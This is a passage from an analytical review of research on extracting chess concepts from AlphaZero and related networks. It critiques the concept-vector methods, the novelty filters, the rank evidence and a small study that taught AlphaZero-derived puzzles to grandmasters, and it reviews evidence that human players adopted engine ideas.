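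Poupart presents two hand-picked features, one apparently for piece safety and one for rook threats. Others were useless, such as a feature for the corner square a1 and one that responded to a single line of play. A linear classifier that used the features to tell good lines from worse ones scored between 0.54 and 0.58, where 1 would be perfect. The dictionary therefore captured little of what makes a line good, and that is the area where new chess knowledge would matter most.

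*Chessformer* applies a transcoder with 8,192 features to Maia-3, a network trained to predict human moves. It shows the first 20 features of each layer, which is a fairer sample than a hand-picked one because the order is arbitrary. Many represent forks and pins, which is unsurprising given the network's training. The researchers couldn't interpret some other features from the positions alone, but could once they saw which squares the features were active on. A feature may therefore look strange because of how it is displayed, even if it represents a familiar idea.

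### Why the confirmed features are familiar

The unlabelled methods find features without using human concepts, but researchers still need those concepts to check what the features mean. To measure precision and recall, they have to write a rule, and they can only write one for a concept they can define. All 21 features that Lin and colleagues checked were therefore bound to be familiar. These are about 0.004 per cent of the total, and researchers can infer almost nothing from them about how much of the rest is familiar.

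The human ratings have a similar bias. A player who doesn't know the idea behind a feature may see only a random collection of squares and rate it as inconsistent. The choice of dictionary can add to the problem. Karvonen and colleagues recommend judging dictionaries by how well their features match known properties of the board, and admit that this depends on researchers' preconceptions. A dictionary of unfamiliar features would do badly on such a test even if it described the network better. A dictionary trained on human games is also unlikely to include a feature for a pattern that rarely occurs in them.

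Low recall is more interesting because it shows that a rule is incomplete. The feature for squares of the king's colour is active on only about one in twelve of the squares that satisfy its rule. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall mainly to feature splitting, in which the dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. For example, the feature for the king's colour might be active only when a certain kind of bishop is on the board. But the narrower condition could also be one that chess players have never named.

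To separate these cases, researchers could take only the squares that satisfy the rule and try to predict which ones the feature is active on. If piece locations and known concepts predict this well, the feature is a narrower version of a familiar idea. If they don't, the feature is worth studying further, though it might still be noise, since some dictionary features reflect errors in the reconstruction.

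### Sorting the unnamed features

Researchers cannot inspect half a million features by hand, so they need a way to choose which ones to study. They could start by discarding features that are almost never active, almost always active, or tied to one square or one game. They could also train a second dictionary from a different random start and keep only the features that appear in both dictionaries.

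Next, they could rank the remaining features by their effect on moves, without naming them. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows that features can have large effects of this kind. It studied Maia-2, an earlier network that predicts the moves of players at a chosen rating, in positions where it blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. At the lowest ratings, Maia-2 chose the best move 14.4 per cent of the time. Strengthening features linked to the relevant chess concept raised this to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent for random features. Jiao and colleagues used labelled concepts to choose the features, but researchers could run the same comparison on unnamed ones.

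A feature with a large effect isn't necessarily useful, because it can push the network towards bad moves, as happened with the g2 pawn. Researchers should check with a deep search or a tablebase whether removing the feature makes the chosen moves worse. They should also test similar features together. BT4 has at least three features, in different layers, for a bishop's control of squares, and removing any one of them changes little because the others remain.

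The last filter compares each feature with Stockfish. Researchers could reuse the flexible model from the remainder test to predict the feature's strength instead of AlphaZero's value. Poor predictions would suggest a quantity that Stockfish lacks, but this test alone would also pick out trivial features. Stockfish's total scores don't reveal which square a knight is on, so the model couldn't use them to predict even the feature for an enemy knight. Researchers would therefore also need to give the model the locations of the pieces, but let it use them only in a simple weighted sum, so that it couldn't work out complicated chess concepts by itself.

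None of these studies has sorted its unnamed features in this way. A feature that passed every filter would improve the network's moves and could not be explained by Stockfish's features or by simple facts about the board. Strong players would then have to compare positions where it is active with similar ones where it is not, and try to describe the difference.

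## Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero's search

A dictionary of learned features doesn't show which features lie behind AlphaZero's best moves. To find concepts behind its choices, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, start with the lines of play that AlphaZero chooses after a search. They then look in its activations for a direction that separates the chosen line from the rejected ones. Each direction is a concept vector, a candidate reason for the choice. They first described the method in a 2023 preprint. Both versions use AlphaZero itself, so the results don't depend on Leela as a stand-in.

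### Choosing positions and lines

Schut and colleagues take positions from AlphaZero's games and keep those where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. A disagreement between two strong networks suggests that the right move depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training, which is more likely to be subtle than what it learned early.

The preprint equates 75 points with an expected score of 0.68 for the stronger version. The standard formula gives

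1 / (1 + 10^(−75/400)) ≈ 0.61

and a score of 0.68 would need a lead of about 131 points. The slip doesn't affect the method, but it makes the two versions look further apart than they are. With an expected score of only 0.61, the stronger version could easily be the one that is wrong in a particular position.

Schut and colleagues next run MCTS from each position. The chosen line is the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search rates best. A rejected line is another path through the same search tree, with a lower value or fewer visits. When two lines have similar values and visit counts, AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary, so they ignore the pair.

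The researchers use whole lines because they are looking for concepts that motivate a plan, and a plan may become visible only over several moves. AlphaZero may choose a line because it increases something, such as the activity of the pieces, or because it avoids something, such as the loss of a piece. To find concepts that involve avoiding something, the researchers reverse the inequalities in the method, which is the same as reversing the sign of the vector. A concept vector alone therefore can't show whether AlphaZero is pursuing one thing or avoiding its opposite.

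### Finding the sparsest vector

Let **z**⁺(*t*) be a layer's activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and **z**⁻(*t*, *j*) the activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off after *j* moves. The method looks for the vector **v** that solves

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · **z**⁺(*t*) ≥ **v** · **z**⁻(*t*, *j*) for every *t* and *j*

So **v** must score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. The method picks the smallest vector that does this, using the same measure of size that kept the earlier probes sparse. Schut and colleagues want a sparse vector because they define a concept as containing nothing irrelevant.

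A vector of zeros solves the formula as written, because it satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible size. But it is useless, because it gives every position the same score. A working version has to rule it out, for example by requiring the chosen line to score at least 1 higher.

With that margin, a layer of only two activations is enough to show how the method works. The numbers here are invented:

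| Position | Activations | Score with **v** = (0.5, 0) | Score with **v** = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen line, after move 1 | (3, 2) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Chosen line, after move 2 | (5, 4) | 2.5 | 4 |
| Rejected line A, after move 1 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rejected line A, after move 2 | (2, 3) | 1.0 | 3 |
| Rejected line B, after move 2 | (6, 3) | 3.0 | 3 |

Suppose first that line A is the only rejected line. Subtracting its activations from those of the chosen line gives (2, 1) after the first move and (3, 1) after the second. If **v** = (*a*, *b*), the constraints are 2*a* + *b* ≥ 1 and 3*a* + *b* ≥ 1, and the smallest solution is (0.5, 0). We would then conclude that the first activation explains AlphaZero's choice.

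Line B shares the first move and branches off at the second. Its difference from the chosen line is (−1, 1), which adds the constraint −*a* + *b* ≥ 1. The old vector violates this constraint because it gives line B a score of 3.0 and the chosen line 2.5. The new solution is (0, 1), so the second activation separates the chosen line from both alternatives, and the first activation was incidental. Schut and colleagues add rejected lines at several depths to remove such noise and make it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts.

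In the real network, a vector is much easier to find. A line of eight moves, with rejected lines branching off at three points, gives 8 + 7 + 6 = 21 comparisons, while a vector for layer 19 has 16,384 entries to adjust. Unless the 21 differences are linearly dependent, some vector will satisfy all the comparisons, even if AlphaZero had no particular reason for its choice. Finding a vector is therefore not evidence of a concept unless the vector also works in positions that weren't used to find it.

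### Tests on familiar concepts

Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts with known labels. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the Lichess blog, lists four kinds: the presence of certain pieces, the concepts built into Stockfish, themes from the Strategic Test Suite, and openings. For these, the method compares positions that contain the concept with positions that don't, and it needs no search.

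According to the preprint, the constraints held in 99 per cent of test cases for the piece concepts at layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into its two heads, and in 76 per cent for the Stockfish concepts. If each test compares one position that has the concept with one that lacks it, a random vector would pass half the time, so 76 per cent is about halfway between chance and a perfect score. The lower score for the Stockfish concepts is understandable, since the network receives the pieces as input but has to compute features such as king safety. But it means that the vectors for Stockfish's features only roughly match those features.

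The preprint also reports that amplifying a concept's vector in the network's activations improved play on puzzles that matched the concept. So the vector can usefully influence the choice of move, which supports the method in general. But a vector extracted from a single position without labels needs its own evidence.

### Teaching a weaker network

The first filter tests whether another network can learn a candidate concept from examples. For each vector, Schut and colleagues search for prototypes, which are other positions where the vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one throughout. They randomly split these prototypes into training and test sets.

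The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero. To make sure that it doesn't already know the concept, they take the latest version whose preferred move matches the fully trained network's in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They then train the student to reduce

Σ KL(π_teacher(*x*), π_student(*x*))

over the training prototypes *x*. Here π is the list of move probabilities from the policy head, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two lists are identical. Afterwards they count how often student and teacher prefer the same move in the test prototypes.

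The researchers report that their method of selecting the student removes 97.6 per cent of the concepts. For the concepts they plot, the student learned much faster from a concept's prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it agreed with the teacher on the test set as often as a network trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps.

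The student also improved more on random positions when it trained on prototypes. The prototypes may be better training material in general, perhaps because they contain harder decisions, so some of the improvement may not come from the concept. A stricter control would train the student on prototypes of a different concept. If those worked just as well, the vector would mostly be picking out instructive positions.

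Prototypes of one concept may also share an opening or a pawn structure, which the student could learn to recognise instead of the concept. Lomasov and colleagues note that the study used only standard chess positions. Prototypes from Chess960 would make it harder for the student to succeed by recognising these shared features.

Even a perfect result would show only that the concept is new to the student, which in the published curves is the network after 16,000 training steps. In the networks that McGrath and colleagues trained, king safety still had little weight in the evaluation at that stage, so if the training runs are comparable, king safety could be new to such a student. Because the filter selects for usefulness and Stockfish's features are useful, it could select a concept that Stockfish already has.

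### Comparing the vector with human games

The second filter concerns novelty to humans. Schut and colleagues ask whether AlphaZero's games or human games provide better building blocks for reconstructing the concept vector. They record the activations for many positions from each source in a table **Z**, with a row for each position and a column for each activation, and apply singular value decomposition:

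**Z** = **UΣV**ᵀ

This produces a set of perpendicular directions from which every row of the table can be rebuilt, ordered by how much each contributes. Let **h**₁, **h**₂ and so on be the directions from human games and **a**₁, **a**₂ and so on those from AlphaZero's. The novelty score for the first *k* directions is

min ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ**h**ᵢ‖² − min ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ**a**ᵢ‖²

where each minimum is over the coefficients βᵢ or γᵢ. If the human directions leave an error of 0.40 and AlphaZero's leave 0.35, to take invented figures, the score is 0.05. A concept passes if its score is positive for every *k* that they try.

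Both versions of the paper take these directions from the columns of **U**, which they describe as a basis for the rows of **Z**. With positions in rows, the columns of **V** contain that basis. Each column of **U** has one entry per position, while a concept vector has one entry per activation. Schut and colleagues used 17,184 positions to study layer 19, where a concept vector has 16,384 entries, so the formula as printed can't produce a vector of the right length. It works if **V** replaces **U**, or if the positions are in columns, so this is probably an error in the notation rather than in the calculation.

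The novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

Most concepts that reach the second filter therefore pass it, and there is reason to expect this even if they aren't novel. Schut and colleagues find the vectors by contrasting lines from AlphaZero's games, which favours activations that vary a lot in those lines. Directions drawn from AlphaZero's games are likely to represent such activations well. The filter also sets no minimum score, so a vector can pass by a tiny margin.

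A control for this would use well-known concepts, such as mobility. Researchers could extract one mobility vector from AlphaZero's games and another from human games, then give both the same test. If only the AlphaZero vector passed, the score would reflect where the vector came from.

### What the rank figures measure

Schut and colleagues offer separate evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. They informally use the rank of the table **Z**, which is the number of independent directions that its rows span, as a stand-in for the number of concepts. They used 17,184 positions from each set of games, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the number of positions wouldn't limit the rank.

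| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games at layer 19, or about 5 per cent, and 227 more at layer 23, which is in the policy head. Schut and colleagues therefore look for new concepts in these two layers. The two sets of games hardly differ at layers 20 and 21, whose sizes match those of layers in the value head, the part of AlphaZero that corresponds most closely to Stockfish's evaluation.

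The same network, with the same concepts, produced all these activations, so the difference in rank must come from the positions. Schut and colleagues argue that greater variety in AlphaZero's positions can't explain the gap at layer 19, because the input has almost the same rank for both sources, slightly lower for AlphaZero.

A small example shows why this reply fails. Suppose the input records only whether a bishop is on d3 and whether a queen is on h5. Suppose also that a layer has three activations: one for the bishop, one for the queen, and one that is 1 only when both are there.

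| Games | Inputs that occur | Rank of input | Activations | Rank of layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| AlphaZero | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

The inputs have equal rank, but AlphaZero's games have a higher rank in the layer because they include a combination that never occurs in the human games. That combination is an attack by a queen and a bishop, which every chess player would understand. The third direction reflects a difference in which positions arise and is not evidence of a difference in knowledge.

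The real input ranks may also be too close to the maximum to reveal much. Pawns can stand on 48 squares and the other five types of piece on 64, which makes 736 combinations of piece, colour and square on one board. Ranks of 730 and 728 suggest that nearly all these combinations occur in both sets of games. Two sets of games could reach the maximum and still differ greatly in which pieces appear together.

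Different openings or longer games might be enough to produce the extra 5 per cent. Researchers could test this by letting AlphaZero play on from positions in grandmaster games, then comparing its continuations with the human ones. They could also calculate the rank of games between players who move at random. If random games, which contain no strategy, had a higher rank than AlphaZero's, rank would be a poor measure of chess knowledge.

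A higher rank also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's span lies outside the human one, because each may include directions that the other lacks. Researchers could count the directions found only in AlphaZero's games by combining the two tables and subtracting the human table's rank, 7,857, from the combined rank.

### What the discovered concepts involve

In an example of one concept that passed both filters, White's natural move is to develop a bishop to e3, but AlphaZero first plays it to g5. Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes to e3, so the detour has changed only the position of that pawn. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a bishop and a knight, which together count as six. Schut and colleagues say that White is better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but losing if it is still on h7.

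The pawn on h6 matters because it exposes Black's castled king. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* adds that it also weakens Black's plan to advance the f-pawn. Stockfish 8's king safety term can already detect this kind of difference, but Stockfish may give it the wrong weight or may not search deeply enough to find the sacrifice that depends on it.

In a second example of the same concept, White's king is on b1 and AlphaZero prepares to sacrifice the b-pawn in front of it to gain space and open the position. The sacrifice trades material and some safety for activity, all of which Stockfish measures. Schut and colleagues say that the discovered concepts often combine known ideas in ways that depart from human principles, and that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material. That sounds more like a new weighting of quantities Stockfish already measures than a new quantity.

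To help interpret a vector, the researchers build a graph that links it to vectors for familiar concepts, some from Stockfish and some from the Strategic Test Suite. The weight of a link depends on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The concept behind the bishop detour has a positive link to space for White, a negative link from space, and positive links in both directions with recapturing. The graphs also connect discoveries with king safety.

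Schut and colleagues suggest that the plan increases White's space and is more likely when White has little of it, which would explain why the two links with space have opposite signs. They connect recapturing with recovering material later in the line. Both explanations are plausible, but they proposed them after making the graph, and a different set of links could probably have been explained as easily. A link also doesn't show how much of the concept can be explained by space. A vector could be closely related to space and still contain something else.

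The method doesn't describe concepts in words, so the researchers had to write descriptions after looking at examples. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) contrast two continuations in a similar way, but have a language model name properties that appear in one and not the other. They score an explanation by how well its ideas generalise to new positions, and their method nearly tripled the average score the same models achieved with direct prompting. Such descriptions would be easier to compare with Stockfish's list of features. But people have probably already written about the properties a language model can name, and the method doesn't look inside AlphaZero's network.

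### Projecting a concept onto Stockfish's features

Neither filter compares the new concepts with Stockfish's features. A concept could pass both and still be a combination of space, mobility and king safety, if the student hadn't learned it and AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than human games did. The novelty filter could also reject an idea that grandmasters know well but Stockfish lacks.

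Schut and colleagues have the materials for a direct comparison, because their method produces vectors for Stockfish's features as well. If **s**₁, **s**₂, …, **s**ₘ are those vectors in one layer, the closest that they can come to a new concept **v** is the combination that minimises

‖**v** − β₁**s**₁ − β₂**s**₂ − … − βₘ**s**ₘ‖²

This combination is the projection of **v** onto the span of Stockfish's features. What remains is the part of **v** outside the span.

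For example, a layer with three activations might have the vector (1, 0, 0) for space, (1, 1, 0) for king safety and (2, 1, 2) for the new concept. Adding the first two gives (2, 1, 0), which is the projection of the new concept onto their span. The remainder, (0, 0, 2), has a squared length of 4, compared with 9 for the whole vector, so by this measure about 44 per cent of the concept lies outside the span.

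In the real network, that percentage would be misleading without a baseline. Even 130 vectors span only 130 of the 16,384 dimensions, so a random vector would on average be more than 99 per cent outside. Familiar concepts might also seem mostly outside, because the method produces sparse vectors, and different starting positions could yield different activations for the same concept. Researchers should therefore extract a second vector for each Stockfish feature from new positions and measure how much of it lies outside the span of the first set. The vector for a new concept would need to lie clearly further outside that span than these second vectors do.

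The angle between two vectors is also less important than the scores they give to positions. The rank figures show that AlphaZero's games reach only about half the dimensions of layer 19, and changing a vector's component in the other half doesn't change any score. In the small example, suppose that the first and third activations are always equal in real positions. The new concept's score, 2*z*₁ + *z*₂ + 2*z*₃, is then 4*z*₁ + *z*₂. This equals the score for king safety plus three times the score for space, so the 44 per cent of the new vector that was outside the span has no effect of its own.

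A better test would therefore predict the concept's score, **v** · **z**, in many positions and measure the share of its variation that the Stockfish vectors do not explain. It could also replace those vectors with the feature values that Stockfish calculates. The test would then not rely on vectors whose constraints held only 76 per cent of the time, and it could use a flexible model instead of a weighted sum, so that any new weighting of the features counts as explained.

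The predictors should also include AlphaZero's expected result. The chosen lines are by definition the ones AlphaZero rates higher, so a vector could separate them from the rejected lines by tracking how good the player's position is. Such a vector might look new compared with Stockfish's features without representing any particular idea.

If Stockfish's features explained only part of a concept, researchers could remove that part and repeat the teaching experiment with the remainder. They would look for prototypes in which the remainder alone separates the chosen line from the rejected ones, and test whether a student learned from them. They could also amplify the remainder and check whether the network played better on the original prototypes. If it didn't, the useful part of the concept was probably the part those features explain.

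The full test needs AlphaZero's activations, and Schut and colleagues say they can't release its code or games. But they have published all the puzzles from their study with grandmasters. Other researchers can calculate Stockfish 8's features along AlphaZero's lines in those puzzles and check whether some weighting of the features favours the moves AlphaZero chose. Researchers would have to fit the weights on some of a concept's puzzles and test them on the rest, because with enough features some weighting will fit almost any handful of positions.

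## Whether grandmasters could learn the extracted concepts

A concept that a weaker network can learn might still be too hard for people, or strong players might already know it. To find out, Schut and colleagues gave puzzles based on AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each scored better after studying AlphaZero's solutions, but the study is too small to show how large the gain is, and some of it may not have come from learning the concepts.

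### The three phases

The grandmasters worked at home on three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. For each puzzle, they had to choose a move and write down their reasoning.

| Phase | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solve 12 or 16 puzzles | 2 hours |
| 2 | Study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis | 1 hour |
| 3 | Solve new puzzles on the same concepts | 2 hours |

The researchers say that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the Phase 1 puzzles twice, so each saw about 24 to 32 different positions. A grandmaster with 12 puzzles per phase had ten minutes to solve each one and five to study its solution.

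The solutions gave AlphaZero's main line and a few alternatives, from a search of up to 10,000 simulations, but no explanations. The researchers also didn't tell the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept, leaving them to notice what the positions had in common.

### How large the gain was

The journal version by Schut and colleagues gives the number of correct answers without saying which grandmaster is which:

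| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint lists the fourth grandmaster's Phase 3 score as 44 per cent, which corresponds to 7 of 16, so the last total may be 24 of 52.

If we treat every answer as independent, the standard error of the overall gain is

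√(0.25 × 0.75 / 52 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 51) ≈ 0.092

The gain is 22 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 40. The true interval may be wider, because one player's answers to puzzles on the same concept probably aren't independent.

Schut and colleagues instead calculate the gain by concept, reporting an average of 0.85 more correct answers per concept. Their standard error of 0.12 would leave almost no doubt that the grandmasters improved, but it doesn't fit their other figures. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, for a total gain of 11. The most even changes that fit these totals are five rises of two, three rises of one, three zeros and two falls of one. Their standard deviation is 1.14, so the standard error is at least 1.14 / √13, or 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5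 extra answers per concept. The gain still looks real, but it is much less certain than it would be with the published standard error.

The overall gain also depends heavily on the first grandmaster, who solved nothing in Phase 1. The other three went from solving 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a gain of 16 percentage points with an interval from −5 to 38.

### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

One grandmaster went from none of four to two of four on the concept behind the bishop detour described earlier. In chess notation, N, B and Q stand for knight, bishop and queen, x marks a capture, and O-O means castling on the king's side. The line with the queen sacrifice goes as follows:

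| Moves | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9.Bg5 h6 | White's bishop goes to g5, and a black pawn advances to attack it |
| 10.Be3 O-O | The bishop retreats, and Black castles behind the advanced pawn |
| 11.Nxd4 exd4 | The players exchange knights |
| 12.Qxd4 Ng4 | White's queen takes a pawn. Black's knight moves out of the way of the bishop on g7, which now attacks the queen |
| 13.hxg4 Bxd4 | White takes the knight and lets Black take the queen |
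| 14.Bxd4 | White takes the bishop that captured the queen |

White has given up the queen for a bishop, a knight and a pawn, but Black has lost the bishop that guarded the squares around its king. White can also advance the g4 pawn to g5 to attack the pawn on h6, which would open lines towards the king. If Black's pawn were still on h7, the advance would attack nothing, which helps explain why the sacrifice would then lose.

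In Phase 1 the grandmaster played the bishop straight to e3. That move doesn't lose, because White can later recapture on d4 with the bishop and keep the queen. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever" because a pawn on h6 makes Black's plan of advancing the f-pawn less effective and gives White a target. Neither reason involves the queen sacrifice, which isn't in AlphaZero's main line either. In that line, Black exchanges knights on f3 first and White keeps the queen.

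*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* uses this puzzle to question how much the grandmasters learned, arguing that players often know a concept and notice it in a position but reject the right move because they miss something later in the line. A wrong answer may show only that people calculate less well than AlphaZero. The objection is strong here because provoking a pawn weakness is a familiar idea and the sacrifice comes four moves after the bishop's detour.

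In Phase 3, the same grandmaster found two moves that restrain the opponent before starting anything active. In one, Black's bishop goes to c6 to discourage White from advancing a pawn to f4. If White advances anyway, Black's queen lines up behind the bishop to attack the pawn on e4. Recapturing on f4 with a pawn would then lose the e4 pawn, and recapturing with the rook would leave White's pawns weaker. In the other, a white bishop goes to b3 and ties a black rook to the defence of a pawn.

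Schut and colleagues suggest that this grandmaster learned the concept, but luck could also explain the improvement. If studying the solutions had no effect and every puzzle had the same 36 per cent chance of being solved (the average over both phases), a concept would still go from no correct answers to at least two about 8 per cent of the time. We would therefore expect about one such jump among 13 concepts.

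### A plan that the grandmaster rejected

Another concept involves playing for space while behind in material. In Phase 1, a grandmaster faced a position where White is a pawn down but Black's pieces are passive. The grandmaster correctly advanced a pawn to g4, but missed AlphaZero's continuation, a quiet queen move to g2 and a slow advance of the kingside pawns. White has no need to hurry because Black has no active plan.

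The Phase 3 puzzle again has White behind in material. AlphaZero advances its a-pawn to a4. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black can reply with a rook move to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero considers that rook badly placed and simply continues with the pawn:

18.a4 Rc5 19.a5 Be7 20.a6

The pawn's advance weakens Black's pawn structure. If Black then moves the bishop to f6, White advances another pawn to d4, where it attacks the rook. White's king stays in the centre, although most players would want to castle.

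Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster didn't learn this concept, and suggest that learning it may take more examples. But the grandmaster had seen both AlphaZero's move and Black's best reply. The disagreement was over whether White's space and Black's misplaced rook are worth more than the missing material. Any strong player is familiar with both sides of that comparison, so this is a good example of a new weighting.

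### Other explanations for the gain

The study had no control group. By Phase 3, each grandmaster had studied at least a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions and could have learned what its answers tend to look like. This seems especially likely after one puzzle, in which the grandmaster chose to sacrifice a bishop for an attack. The sacrifice leads only to a draw, while AlphaZero kept its advantage with a quiet pawn move to f3. Afterwards the grandmaster called the sacrifice "too emotional". A player who learns from this to distrust sacrifices may choose quieter moves in every later puzzle, whichever concept it illustrates.

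Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may have primed the grandmasters to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. But they argue that players this experienced routinely look for such moves anyway, and should be harder to prime than weaker players. This argument is reasonable for general alertness, but even a world champion can learn from 12 solutions what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play.

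In their experiment on networks, the researchers controlled for this by also training a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The equivalent for people would be a second group of grandmasters who study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. If both groups improved equally, the gain wouldn't come from the particular concepts.

The puzzles also differed between Phases 1 and 3. The researchers assigned them to the phases at random, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder than the other. Giving half of the grandmasters the two sets in reverse order would have reduced this problem.

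Another difficulty is that the study counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues checked AlphaZero's evaluation of each position by letting it play the position out against itself, so the check also depended on AlphaZero. They didn't require its move to be clearly better than the alternatives. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero moved a rook to d1, and the researchers concede that White had many other viable moves. In another, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves also drew but gave the opponent chances to make mistakes, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". A player who learned to match AlphaZero there would score higher in the study but do worse against people.

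Some of the scoring rules, however, could understate what the grandmasters learned. An answer counted as wrong if the move was right but the reasoning was not. In Phase 3 the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, and they got no credit for mentioning it. They may therefore have learned to notice ideas that they didn't yet trust. A deep search by several engines would give a fairer score, because it could measure how much worse each chosen move was than the best one.

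Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. They also suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) cites the study as a case of grandmasters applying concepts after only a few examples, but doesn't repeat the experiment.

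Other researchers could repeat the study, because the puzzles are public. Suppose half of the gain came from practice and priming, so that a control group would score 36 per cent in the final phase while the group taught the concepts scored 47. The study would need about 310 answers from each group, or 26 grandmasters solving 12 puzzles each, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. There are far more than 52 grandmasters in the world, although few are as strong as the four who took part.

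### How new the ideas were

The grandmasters described some of AlphaZero's moves as "something new" or "not natural". But the player who had wanted to sacrifice the bishop called AlphaZero's quiet alternative "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective".

Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant in a position. Players learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety in the opening, and these rules influence which moves they consider. AlphaZero never learned these rules. It also puts less weight on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In one puzzle, most players would continue an attack on the king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side, which the researchers say is the only way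 to keep White's advantage. These differences again suggest that AlphaZero weights familiar quantities differently rather than using a new one.

Some of AlphaZero's answers may also depend on calculation. In one puzzle it moves its queen to a1, which looks risky because Black can attack on the other side of the board. The move works because of a tactical reply a couple of moves later, and Schut and colleagues attribute the difference between AlphaZero and human players here to AlphaZero's greater computing capacity. A grandmaster who missed the move may only have needed more time to calculate.

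In the journal version, Schut and colleagues defend the novelty of the concepts differently. They argue that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing ideas because words are tied to those ideas, and that a new concept may need a new word. They are right that a concept can be new even if its description sounds familiar. But a familiar description isn't evidence of novelty either, so researchers have to support the claim with measurements, such as the share of the concept that Stockfish's features can predict.

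### Players who adopted ideas from engines

Top players had begun to learn from AlphaZero before this study, mainly from its published games. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in June 2019 that its influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style". New In Chess describes games from that year in which he pushed his h-pawn towards the enemy king, an idea that has its own chapter in Sadler and Regan's *Game Changer*.

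The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta looked systematically for AlphaZero's influence on human players, using its sudden appearance as a natural experiment. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), at least the player with the highest classical rating in history, Carlsen, learned and adopted AlphaZero's new ideas, and other players may have done so too. A finding about one player is hard to generalise, and Carlsen could have changed his style for other reasons.

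In the same post, the economist Tyler Cowen accepts that AlphaZero contributed ideas, including advancing the h-pawn and occasionally moving the queen to the corner, but thinks they improved play only slightly. He expects that better endgame study with ordinary engines would help good players much more.

The largest study of elite chess supports his doubts. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared 11.6 million decisions by players with the recommendations of strong engines. It found that the quality of play rose fairly steadily over four decades, and that neural-network engines had no significant effect on the best players, at least up to 2021. An earlier analysis of 2.8 million decisions, *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalić and Vaci), had linked those engines to a substantial improvement, so the conclusion seems to depend on the data and method. Comparing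 moves with an engine's recommendations would also miss players who adopted a new style without making better moves.

The evidence from Go is stronger. Choi and colleagues, as summarised by Bilalić and colleagues, found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. Another study compared players who had access to the new programs with Korean players doing military service, who did not. Only those with access improved significantly. The grandmaster study had no such comparison group.

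Go players may have improved just by memorising the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) reports that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program much more often since 2017, which is consistent with copying. But Shin and colleagues (2023) found that Go players also made more novel moves after the programs appeared, and that greater novelty was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) describes their result as a remarkable increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021.

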